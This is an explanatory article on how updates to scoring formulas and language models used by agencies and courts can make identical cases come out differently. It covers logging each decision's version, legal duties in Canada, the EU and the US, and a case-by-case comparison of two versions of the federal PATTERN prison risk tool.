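# Unequal decisions caused by model version changes in agencies and courts

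## Model versions, like cases and where inconsistency comes from

Public agencies and courts use software to score, sort or recommend outcomes in cases about welfare benefits, immigration status, detention and sentencing. When that software changes, the result of a case can depend on the date it is processed. Suppose two people apply for the same disability benefit with identical medical records, work histories and ages. The agency processes one file on Monday, installs an update overnight and processes the other on Tuesday. The first applicant scores just above the approval threshold and gets the benefit, while the second scores just below it and gets nothing. The law and the evidence were the same on both days.

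A version is one fixed state of a decision tool: its model, its weights (the numbers that set how much each fact counts), its cut points (the scores at which a case moves from one category to the next), the outputs it may give, its instructions and its reference material. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if no one gives it a new number. A version effect is a difference in result on the same facts caused by the version change rather than by chance, new law or new evidence. The best-documented version changes so far concern scoring formulas such as PATTERN, which the US Bureau of Prisons uses to rate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but the definitions also apply to language models that summarise files or draft decisions.

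### Tools that decide and tools that advise

Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, describes adjudication as resolving what individuals may claim from the government, what rights they hold against it and what they owe it. This includes decisions on disability benefits, veterans' benefits, immigration status, licences and civil fines. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the US law on how federal agencies act, defines adjudication more formally as the process by which an agency formulates an order, meaning all or part of a final disposition in any matter other than rule making. A risk score is usually something an official considers in reaching an order, and is seldom an order itself. Courts that use risk scores in sentencing fall outside the statute, but the same problem arises there.

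Some tools determine the outcome of a case. The US Social Security Administration uses a grid that gives a yes or a no for each combination of a claimant's age, education and capacity for physical effort. If an agency puts such a grid into software and lets its answer stand, a change to one cell changes the result for everyone who falls in it. Other tools affect only the process around the decision. Bell describes a Social Security model that estimates how likely a claim is to succeed and moves the likely ones to the front of the queue, while a judge within the agency still decides each claim. An update to that model could leave every outcome unchanged and still make one of two identical applicants wait longer. The same agency's Insight program checks draft decisions for mistakes, such as citations to regulations that do not exist, so a new version would change which mistakes an adjudicator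 gets the chance to fix.

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, mapped federal agencies' use of AI both to make decisions and to support them. On Bell's reading of the report, agencies mostly used the results to help officials decide. A version change that alters a tool's output therefore doesn't always alter the decision. It does when the output binds the official, but an official who isn't bound may follow the new output, ignore it or never look at it.

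### What an update can change

The parts of a tool differ in what a change to them does, and in who has the power to make it.

| Part of the tool | What a change does | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Makes a fact, such as age or a past conviction, count for more or less | The agency, or a contractor working for it |
| Cut points | Moves people between categories while their scores stay the same | The agency |
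| Permitted outputs | Adds or removes a result that the tool can give | The agency |
| Instructions to a language model | Alters what the model looks for in a file and how it frames its answer | The agency, or the vendor of the product |
| Reference documents | Alters the guidance, case summaries or country reports that the tool consults | The agency, or an outside publisher |
| Underlying model | Replaces the system that reads the file and produces the output | The model's supplier |

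A change that looks minor can have a large effect. For example, US immigration authorities removed the option to recommend release from their detention tool, so it could no longer do so however it weighted the facts of a case.

Whether the agency chose the update depends a good deal on how it got the tool. Bell notes that agencies had built a majority of the algorithms in the 2020 survey themselves, and an agency that builds its own algorithm can decide when to change it. An agency that rents a language model over the internet has less control. The supplier may retire the model or change it without changing its name, and the agency may get to choose only the week it switches, if that. Its contract may let it keep a fixed version for a time. Bell also raises the possibility of a machine-learning system that keeps updating as new data arrive. Unless the agency freezes such a system at intervals,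 it may produce a new version every working day without anyone deciding that it should.

### When two cases are alike

Like cases do not differ in any respect that the governing law treats as relevant. Under a disability rule that considers age, education and physical capacity, two claimants can be alike even if they have different names, home towns and employers. If the rule treats claimants differently from age 50, a 49-year-old and a 50-year-old are not alike, even if their files otherwise match. In asylum law, the relevant facts include whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and whether the reason for the persecution is race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group.

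The rule for deciding which cases are alike has to come from outside the software. A new version may take account of a fact that the old one ignored, such as how many times a person has moved house. If likeness depended on which facts the software uses, every update would be justified, because the people it treated differently would differ in something the software had just begun to measure.

The date on which a case is processed is not normally a relevant fact. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) write in *Refugee Roulette*, a study of US asylum decisions, that courts follow precedent partly to make it less likely that two very similar cases, one decided in December 2006 and the other in January 2007, will come out very differently. The date does become relevant when the law changes, as when a legislature amends the statute or a new regulation takes effect. Some facts also depend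 on the date, such as an applicant's age or the conditions in a country.

Bell separates legislative rules, which an agency usually adopts after public notice and comment and which have the force of law, from guidance rules, which steer junior officials without changing the legal standard. If an update puts a new legislative rule into effect, the Monday and Tuesday applicants are no longer like cases. If it reflects new guidance, it is harder to say whether they are like cases, because the agency's policy has changed but the statute that both applicants must satisfy has not. If it reflects neither, there is no legal ground for treating them as different.

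### Five sources of different results

A change of model version is only one possible explanation when two like cases end differently. The law, the agency's policy or the facts may have changed, a different official may have decided, or the tool may have given different answers by chance.

Changes in policy and personnel can shift decisions substantially without any software. TRAC, a research project that publishes data on US immigration courts, found in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) that three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points. Over the last two of those years, 279 judges left the bench, equal to about 38 percent of the number in post at the end of fiscal 2024. If the courts had installed a scoring tool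 halfway through, much of the shift would have looked like the tool's effect in a simple comparison of denial rates before and after. TRAC warns that a judge's denial rate also reflects the types of cases on the docket, how many applicants are in detention, and current policy.

Changed facts are easier to rule out in a single case than in a group of cases. In a single case, new evidence such as a medical report appears in the file. Across a group, a change in who applies can raise or lower an agency's approval rate even if the agency treats each kind of applicant as before, and individual files don't show that change.

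A fixed formula always returns the same score for the same inputs, but a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same version can recommend approval on one run and refusal on the next. Two applicants with similar cases may therefore get different answers from the same version. An investigator who runs each file once under the old version and once under the new will mistake some of that randomness for an effect of the update.

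The version effect is the difference that remains when the file, the law and the official are the same and chance is accounted for. Agencies also carry out policy by changing software, so a version effect has to be distinguished from a change in the law. If a new rule exists and the update only applies it, the difference comes from the law, but if the policy changed only in the update, the difference is a version effect, even if it was deliberate.

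### How often human officials disagree

Human adjudicators decided like cases differently long before this software existed, and a version effect is hard to judge without knowing how often they do so. The best-known figures come from *Refugee Roulette*, which found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions, shows that the spread is still wide, with individual judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranging from 4.8 to 97.1 percent.

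Grant rates do not measure disagreement, though. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) centres its criticism of the earlier work on this point. Given the same files, two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case, on none, or on any share in between. If one judge grants a share *p* and the other a share *q* of the same cases, their rate of agreement must lie between |*p* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *q*|. For the Miami pair, that range is 7 to 17 percent, so a gap that wide would prove heavy disagreement if the two had seen comparable cases. Auerbach and Sobel reply that such pairs are extremes, and that judges in one court do not always receive the same mix of cases or even serve in the same years.

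Their own estimate covers asylum applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest immigration courts. For each of 92,218 cases, they paired the judge first assigned with another picked at random from those holding hearings on the same day. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each judge was to grant asylum, given the applicant's nationality, language, filing year and other recorded facts. They estimate that, averaged over the courts, the two judges would agree in 62.7 to 88.4 percent of cases. If only the recorded facts made the judges more likely to agree, the rate would be about 73 percent. They prefer 78.2 percent, which assumes that evidence missing from the data, such as the strength of testimony, increases agreement about as much as the recorded facts do. At that rate, two judges would differ in roughly 22 cases out of 100.

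That is a usable baseline, with reservations. No two judges decided the same file, so the 78 percent depends on an assumption about unrecorded evidence. The study also counts abandoned, withdrawn and otherwise closed applications as "not granted". These make up about 60 percent of the total, and disagreement may well be higher among cases decided on the merits. In New York, which handled about a third of all cases, estimated agreement is only about 60 percent if judges share nothing beyond the recorded facts.

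Judges disagree partly because some are stricter than others. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) removes the effect of strictness and measures the disagreement that remains. In Canada's Federal Court, a refused refugee claimant needs one judge to find the case arguable and a second to accept it after a full hearing, and Norris used the second ruling to check the first. Judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed on 13 percent of all claimants. Because the court approves few claimants, this means an equally strict colleague would refuse 58 percent of those an average judge approves. The same choice of denominator matters when reporting the effect of a model version change, because a change that affects a small share of all files can affect most of the successful ones.

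Norris also recounts a 1974 experiment in which Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 federal judges identical cases and asked for sentences. The sentences varied widely, and a few habitually harsh or lenient judges accounted for little of the variation. The cases were hypothetical, but because every judge had the same ones, differences between cases can't explain the variation. An average disagreement rate can also hide which kinds of cases judges disagree on. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted small decision trees to the rulings of 21 judges and tested how well one judge's model predicted another's decisions. One pair of judges disagreed in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

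The evidence on benefits is more limited but points the same way. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a review of 23 studies from 12 countries, in which experts' judgments of a claimant's capacity to work had low to fair reproducibility. Structured evaluations were more reproducible.

### Four kinds of update

Bell expects algorithms to make adjudication more uniform, and a fixed formula does so until someone changes it. Human officials disagree with one another on any given day, whereas a model update applies a new standard to every later case. How to judge the resulting difference between earlier and later cases depends on the reason for the update.

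An agency may change versions to correct an error. If the old version counted one conviction twice, for example, it misapplied the rule. Later applicants get the right result, but the decisions in all cases closed before the correction are now in doubt.

An agency may also recalibrate a model that has no defect, re-estimating weights or moving cut points so that scores match newer data. Suppose people with a score of 60 used to reoffend 30 percent of the time and now do so 20 percent of the time. The old and new settings can both have been sound for their periods, but two people with the same facts will be placed in different categories if one is scored before the change and the other after.

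An agency can also change policy through software. To get fewer approvals or more detention, it can move a cutoff or delete an output while leaving the published rule unchanged. Bell expects judges to be uneasy about opaque changes to decision rules made outside the notice-and-comment procedure.

It is often the supplier that replaces the model. The new model may be more accurate on average and still reverse the result in particular cases, some in the applicant's favour and some against. No one may have intended these reversals or be able to give a reason for them.

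A single release can mix all of these, and the same edit can belong to more than one kind. Lowering a cut point from 60 to 55 is recalibration if "high risk" still means the same likelihood of reoffending, and a change of policy if the agency has decided to call less risky people high risk. The code looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart someone would need the data the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time.

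## Recording which version decided each case

To learn how an update affected people's cases, an investigator needs records from before the update. The agency has to make most of them on the day it decides each case, because nobody can rebuild them later from the decision letter.

### What to store

The record starts with an identifier unique to one version. A product name or release number isn't enough, since it may stay the same after an update. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file, is safer because it changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. An agency can hash the weights, cut points, instructions and reference documents separately, so the log also shows which part changed.

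The agency has to keep the inputs the tool received, which may differ from those in the case file. Software may turn a date of birth into an age band, misread a scanned page or cut off a long medical record after the first forty pages. If the agency keeps only the case file, a later run may differ from the original because the conversion software has changed.

A language model also has settings, such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that engineers can redesign any program that makes random choices so that it derives them all from one recorded number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then replay the decision. An agency that rents its model can do this only if the supplier allows it.

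The log should record the score as well as the category, because someone one point below the cutoff and someone twenty points below it are both "refused". It also needs to record whether the official saw the output before deciding, whether they followed it, and why.

All of this describes the old version, but running it again requires a working copy and the other software it depends on. The table shows an invented log entry for a disability claim. A language model reads the medical records, and a formula then scores the claim.

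| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Claim 20417, processed 9 March 2026, 14:06 |
| Law applied | Disability regulation as in force on 1 January 2026 |
| Version | Release 4.2, with separate hashes for formula, cut points, instructions and guidance documents |
| Language model | Dated model name that the agency requested, and the name that the supplier's system returned |
| Inputs | Age 52; secondary education; 61 pages of medical records, saved as the text the model received |
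| Settings | Randomness 0.2; seed 7731 |
| Model's output | "Can lift 10 kg occasionally", with page references |
| Formula's output | Score 58; approval at 60 or above; recommendation to refuse |
| Official's action | Officer 113 read the recommendation, then the file, and agreed; reasons attached |
| Decision | Refused; letter sent 11 March 2026 |
| Working copy | Release 4.2 in the agency's archive; last successful test run 2 March 2026 |

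If release 4.3 lowers the cut point to 57 and changes nothing else, the investigator can tell from the stored score that this claimant would have passed, without running anything. If the release instead changes the instructions to the language model, the investigator has to run the saved text through both releases. An entry with only the date and the word "refused" would not be enough for either comparison.

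Such an entry holds sensitive medical data, and privacy rules may require the agency to delete it after a time. The agency can keep a hash of the inputs after deleting them, but no one can run a hash through a new model version. It can only help confirm that a surviving copy of the inputs is genuine.

### How the record fails

An agency that rents a language model usually has no copy of it. After the supplier retires the model, the agency still has the old answers in its logs but can't run any more files through that model. It therefore can't do a new paired re-run, which means putting the same case files through two versions and comparing the results case by case. To prepare, the agency can run a large sample of files through the old model and its replacement before the retirement date and keep both sets of results. It can also negotiate longer access, or choose a model whose weights it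 can download and store.

A model change is harder to notice when the supplier makes it without telling the agency. A supplier may offer a model under both a general name, which refers to the latest release, and a dated name, which stays with one release. If the agency's software requests the model by its general name, the log shows the same name before and after the change, so an investigator can't tell from it when the new version began deciding cases. The agency can solve this by logging the name that the supplier's system returns with each answer, if that name identifies the exact release. Otherwise, the agency can run the same test files every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers.

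Old inputs are often lost when a database is updated. A benefits system may store only a claimant's current income, overwriting the old figure whenever it changes. If an investigator then re-runs last year's claims on this year's database, they can't tell whether a different decision came from the new model version or from changed facts. To prevent this, the agency has to save a copy of the inputs with each decision.

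The log may also be wrong. Kroll and colleagues note that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to show events that never happened, so careful organisations restrict access to them or send them to a separate system. They add that if a system keeps updating itself, even full disclosure of its code and data isn't enough to reproduce its behaviour, which also depends on exactly when and how it interacted with its surroundings.

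These gaps create more work when a tool turns out to be faulty. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. If an agency finds a fault like that in one release, it has to review every case unless it knows which ones the release was used in. Written rules may not show what the old release did. The paper quotes one state's claim that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules, and a saved copy may be the only full record of what such a system learned.

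### Proving that one policy applied to everyone

Outsiders still have to trust the agency that wrote the log. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments to reduce the need for that trust. A commitment is a short string computed from a file, and it comes with an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that fits it. A benefits agency would use the method as follows.

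1. Before it decides the first case, the agency computes a commitment to its decision policy, meaning the software with its weights and cut points. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal.
2. In each case, the agency makes two more commitments, one to the inputs and one to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome.
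4. Anyone can check the proof. If the proofs in all cases refer to the same policy commitment, the same policy produced all the outcomes. The public has learned neither the policy nor anyone's personal data.
5. If an applicant challenges the result, a court can order the agency to hand over the policy, the inputs and the opening keys, and can check them against the published commitments.

If the tool makes random choices, the seed must come from a source that the agency doesn't control. Otherwise officials could try different seeds until the program gave the answer they wanted. Kroll and colleagues suggest a public draw, or the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every few minutes.

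The method would make version changes visible. After an update, the agency would need a new policy commitment, and every later proof would refer to it. Two applicants could find out whether the same version had handled their cases, even if the agency kept both versions secret.

The proof would not show that either version was lawful. A formula that counts one conviction twice passes every check as long as it does so for everyone. An agency could replace its policy every week and publish a valid commitment each time, and the proofs would show the changes but not the reasons for them. The proofs cover the inputs the agency committed to, even if those inputs were false. Where an official can depart from the tool's recommendation, a proof about the recommendation does not cover the final decision.

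An agency might also commit to a meaningless file, or destroy the opening key. Kroll and colleagues accept that observers would then know the agency had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight body could punish the agency and assume the missing file would have counted against it, much as US courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Another obstacle is that the methods can be inefficient for some applications, as the article acknowledges. An agency that rents a language model doesn't have the weights, so the supplier would have to make the commitment and help with the proofs. Publishing a dated commitment to each version, without the proofs, takes much less work. It would still stop the agency from secretly altering its archived copy, but not from using a different version to decide a case.

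### The Model and System Dossier

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from the administrative record, whereas Kroll and colleagues start from computer science. The record is the file of evidence and reasons that a US agency compiles when it acts and that courts use to review the action. Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to it whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would describe the system's role in the decision, its data, its test results, its monitoring plan, the explanations it can produce, the officials responsible for it and the terms of any vendor contract. Systems with higher stakes would need more detail.

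The dossier would also contain a change log, where the agency would record whether it had retrained or fine-tuned the model, switched data sources, or changed how inputs or outputs were processed, and why. Challengers could point to gaps in the dossier in court. If the agency kept the dossier properly and passed an independent audit, the court would presume that the technical side of its action was reasonable.

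A change log covers the system as a whole, so it can't replace a log entry for each case. If half of an agency's offices install a release in March and the rest in May, the date of an April decision isn't enough to identify which release produced it. An investigator would need both the change log and the entry for that case.

Caputo also wants a duty to give notice when an update significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. An agency might ask whether approval rates moved by more than a threshold it set in advance, whether the model now relies on different factors, whether one group fares worse, or whether the system has a new architecture. If the change is material, the agency would update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect.

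How agencies measure an update's effect matters, because an update that turns 500 approvals into refusals and 500 refusals into approvals leaves the approval rate unchanged. A threshold on rates alone would miss these changes. Agencies might detect them by asking Caputo's question about reasoning, since he suggests testing the model on the same cases before and after retraining.

Caputo presents the notice as less demanding than full public notice and comment. He also argues that an update which materially alters the standard applied in effect amends the rule, and should go through the existing amendment process. He doesn't draw a firm line between updates that need only notice and those that need an amendment, and an agency would have an incentive to treat its updates as needing only notice. An agency also can't announce a change that its vendor never disclosed. Caputo wants contracts to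 secure audit rights, access to data and the ability to switch vendors. Requiring vendors to give advance notice of model changes would also help.

### Duties on logs, testing and changes

Canada's federal rules come close to requiring everything needed to compare a system's versions. The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to tools that make or assist administrative decisions by federal institutions, including rule-based systems and simple statistical models. If a department uses proprietary software, it must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must retain the right to test these versions, and to let outside experts test them, for an audit, an investigation or a court case. Departments must also document the system's decisions, keep its data traceable and update their published impact assessment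 when the system's functions or scope change.

The duty to hold every released version is hard to apply to a language model that runs only on the supplier's computers. It is also unclear whether "software components" include the cut points and instructions that a department writes itself. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed extending the duty from proprietary components to all software components and requiring departments to document each time an official overrode the system. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The summary in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions more transparency and stronger testing and monitoring, but is too general to show whether the amendments included those two proposals.

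The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many tools used in public benefits, asylum and the courts as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the agency using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for benefit cases, which may be reassessed years later. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. It must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, but it does not record which version decided each case.

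Under the Act, an update is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. An update that the provider planned for can therefore reverse many individual results without requiring a new assessment, as long as the system still complies. The Act's recitals also exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so some fixed scoring tools may fall outside the Act.

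These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament approved their postponement on 16 June 2026, as the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports. The Council followed on 29 June, according to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including benefits and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

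In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, replaced its 2024 memoranda on AI in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. Broadly, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, according to the OMB inventory that Caputo cites. A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, calls for contract terms under which vendors notify agencies before adding new AI features or components.

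Both memoranda are about managing systems, and neither binds courts or the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance. Caputo wants his dossier written into administrative law partly so that litigants can enforce it, which is hard to do with internal guidance.

### What the affected person learns

None of these texts expressly entitles a person to know which version handled their case. Under the Canadian directive, departments give notice that an automated system will make or help make the decision, except at the lowest impact level, and explain how and why they decided. Under the Government of Canada's 2024 draft, someone refused a benefit should learn the main factors behind the output, such as the scoring or weights, and how officials used the output. The draft did not list the version among the things to disclose. Two people whose letters gave the weights might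 notice a difference, but only if they found each other and compared letters.

The EU's AI Act will require agencies to tell people when a listed high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. It also provides for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not require the agency to state the version. In Canada, the right to test old versions belongs to the government, so a claimant who suspects that an update changed the result would have to persuade an auditor or a court to look. An agency could make this much easier by printing the version identifier on the decision letter, along with the date that version came into use.

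## Comparing two versions on the same cases: the federal prison risk score

An agency that has kept its inputs and a working copy of each version can measure how an update affected people by running both versions on the same cases. The US Department of Justice has published the results of one such comparison for PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, along with the tool's points and cut points.

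Congress ordered the Department to build a tool of this kind in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Department released the first version in July 2019. After public comment, it removed two items that it thought made racial disparities worse, according to *Predicting Recidivism* (2022), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency. The Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners with the revised tool, version 1.2, in January 2020.

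PATTERN puts each prisoner in one of four risk categories: minimum, low, medium or high. The category affects how soon a person can leave prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days for every 30 days of participation instead of 10. They can also apply the credits towards an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. People at medium or high risk generally can't, so the line between low and medium matters most. Some offences make a person ineligible whatever the score.

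### From points to a category

PATTERN is a fixed formula with up to 15 items, such as age, criminal history, past violence, education, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Each answer adds or subtracts points. Men and women each have their own tool for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. General recidivism means a rearrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding most traffic offences. Violent recidivism means a rearrest for a suspected act of violence. The Bureau scores every prisoner on both tools for their sex, converts each score into a category using cut points, and uses the higher category.

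A hypothetical 28-year-old male prisoner has a high school diploma and committed a serious act of violence between five and ten years ago. He scores zero on every other item. In version 1.2, he gets 28 points for his age and 6 for the violence on the general tool, and loses 4 for the diploma, for a total of 30. On the violent tool, he gets 16 for his age and 6 for the violence, and loses 2 for the diploma, for a total of 20. "Low" covers 9 to 30 on the general tool and 7 to 24 on the violent tool, so he is low risk overall. One more point on the general tool would make him medium risk.

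The developers used records of people released from federal prison to estimate how strongly each item predicted reoffending, then converted the estimates into whole-number points. Age had a coefficient of 0.07 in the men's general tool, so the points rise by 7 with each younger age band, from 0 for the oldest of the six bands to 35 for the youngest. If better data had raised the coefficient to 0.08, the youngest men would have scored 5 points higher with no change in their behavior.

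### What was wrong with version 1.2

In August 2020, the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review the tool. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the errors they found.

Some errors were typos in the published scoring rules. On the women's violent tool, criminal history could add up to 20 points instead of 10. Medium risk started at 20, so a woman with a long record could reach it on criminal history alone. The points for recent serious misconduct were double the correct value on the men's violent tool and half the correct value on the women's general tool. On the men's general tool, the cutoff between minimum and low risk was two points too high.

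The developers had also made errors in the data they used to estimate the weights. They had used each person's age at release, although staff score prisoners on their age at assessment. They had counted the programmes people joined instead of those they finished, and had treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. In their data, people who completed both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind. Bureau staff scored these items as the manual described them, so the weights they applied had been estimated from different measurements.

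The Bureau could fix the typing errors by correcting the score sheets, but the data errors required re-estimating the whole formula, because a mistake in one variable can distort the weights of the others. When Hester and Labrecque re-estimated the models with corrected data, 37 of 60 weights changed.

### Running both versions on the same prisoners

The two researchers used the new weights to build a provisional version 1.3. They worked out the category of everyone in the Bureau's custody on 28 November 2020 (122,891 men and 7,778 women) under both version 1.2, as the Bureau was then using it, and provisional 1.3. The Bureau's own research office did the same calculations independently. The two teams confirmed that their results matched before comparing the versions.

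Only the version differed between the two runs. PATTERN is a fixed formula, so its noise floor (the share of cases whose result changes when someone runs the same version twice) is zero, and the version change caused every difference in the results.

The researchers also recalculated the old categories instead of using those in the prisoners' files. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that for more than 20 percent of prisoners, the category staff had worked out by hand differed from the one the Bureau's software produced. Staff had saved only the final category, without the points for each item, so the research office had to pull paper forms to find out why. Mistakes were more common in complicated items such as misconduct and programmes. Comparing the recorded categories with provisional 1.3 would have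 mixed these scoring mistakes with the effect of the new version.

The table gives the results for men. Each row is a category under version 1.2, and each column is a category under provisional 1.3.

| Version 1.2 | Minimum in 1.3 | Low in 1.3 | Medium in 1.3 | High in 1.3 | Total in 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,723 | 1,807 | 0 | 0 | 18,530 |
| Low | 645 | 33,822 | 2,335 | 2 | 36,804 |
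| Medium | 0 | 2,793 | 18,782 | 2,536 | 24,111 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3,292 | 40,154 | 43,446 |
| Total in 1.3 | 17,368 | 38,422 | 24,409 | 42,692 | 122,891 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the 109,481 men who stayed in the same category. The other 13,410 men changed category. The 6,680 in the cells above the diagonal moved to a higher one, and the 6,730 in the cells below it moved to a lower one.

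Someone who saw only the totals would greatly underestimate how many men changed category. The number of high-risk men fell by 754 and the number of medium-risk men rose by 298. As few as 1,916 men changing category could have produced all the differences between the two sets of totals. Seven times as many actually did, but most of the moves cancelled out.

### Flip rates

A flip is a case whose result differs between the two runs, and an adverse flip is one that leaves the person worse off. Among men, 13,410 of 122,891 cases flipped, a rate of 10.9 percent. If every move to a higher category counts as adverse, the adverse flip rate is 5.4 percent.

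Many of these flips would not have changed whether a prisoner could use time credits. The 1,807 men who moved from minimum to low could still use their credits, and the 2,536 who moved from medium to high generally couldn't use them under either version. To find the flips that affect release, an investigator can count only the people who move between the two lower categories and the two higher ones.

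| Result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| Changed category | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) |
| Moved up across the low-medium line | 2,337 | 248 |
| Moved down across the low-medium line | 2,793 | 100 |
| Flip rate across the line | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Adverse flips as a share of everyone | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Adverse flips as a share of those at minimum or low risk under 1.2 | 4.2% | 4.3% |

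The last two rows show the same adverse flips with different denominators. Only people in the two lower categories could flip adversely at this line, and among them the rates for women and men are almost equal. As a share of everyone in custody, the rate is much higher for women because about three-quarters of them were in the lower categories, compared with 45 percent of men.

The amount of change found also depends on which output the investigator compares. On the violent tool alone, 26.7 percent of women changed category, probably in large part because version 1.2 had been doubling their criminal history points. Most of those changes did not affect the overall category, because the Bureau uses the higher of the violent and general results, and the general result determined the category for most women.

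### McNemar's test

The flip rate does not show whether a new version is harsher or more lenient overall. McNemar's test addresses that question for results with two possible values, such as "can use credits" and "can't". It sets aside everyone whose result stayed the same and asks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If *b* people flip one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

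(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If flips were equally likely to go either way, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The formula involves no chance, but the people in custody would have been different on another day, and the test allows for that.

For men at the low-medium line, the calculation is (2,337 − 2,793)² / 5,130, which gives 40.5. Provisional 1.3 was therefore slightly more lenient to men, and the imbalance is far too large to be explained by who happened to be in prison that day. For women, the calculation is (248 − 100)² / 348, which gives 62.9, but Provisional 1.3 was harsher to them at the line that affects release. An investigator who pooled the sexes would find 2,893 people moving down and 2,585 moving up, and might report that the new version favoured prisoners.

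An ordinary comparison of percentages can miss such a tilt. The share of men in the two lower categories rose from 45.0 to 45.4 percent. If these figures had come from two separate groups of 122,891 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about six times in a hundred, and most researchers would not treat such a result as firm evidence. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares each man with himself, which removes the variation between men.

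McNemar's test measures the balance between flips in each direction, not the total number of flips. Applying the same arithmetic to all 6,680 upward and 6,730 downward moves among men (strictly a sign test, because there are four categories) gives 0.19, which is no evidence that either direction was more likely. The result would be exactly zero if 50,000 men had moved up and 50,000 down. An agency that reported only this result could say that the update had "no significant effect" even though one man in nine had changed category.

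### Why accuracy figures hide the flips

The totals balanced largely because the researchers had designed them to. Provisional 1.3 was a test version, never used to decide anyone's case. Its new weights changed the scores, so the researchers had to choose new cut points, and they chose ones that matched version 1.2's share of prisoners and reoffending rate in each category as closely as possible. Because each category stayed nearly the same size, about one person had to leave it for each one who entered. The small change in the totals therefore doesn't show that the new weights made little difference to individuals.

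Accuracy figures changed little as well. The usual measure for risk tools is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen former prisoner who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The National Institute of Justice gives values of 0.77 to 0.79 for the four tools in version 1.2 and 0.75 to 0.79 for the finished version 1.3. The samples and data were not identical, so the small difference doesn't show that either version was better.

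An AUC is an average over all such pairs, so two formulas can have the same AUC but misjudge different people. The AUC also doesn't depend on cut points. The Department could move the line between low and medium by ten points without changing the AUC, even though the move would change the prospects of thousands of prisoners.

Reoffending rates for each category can also stay the same when individuals change category. Among the men whose records the researchers used to build the tool, 31 percent of those rated low risk under version 1.2 reoffended, compared with 32 percent under version 1.3. For medium risk, the figures were 54 and 55 percent. If two men are equally likely to reoffend, and one moves from low to medium and loses the use of his credits while the other moves from medium to low and gains it, neither rate changes.

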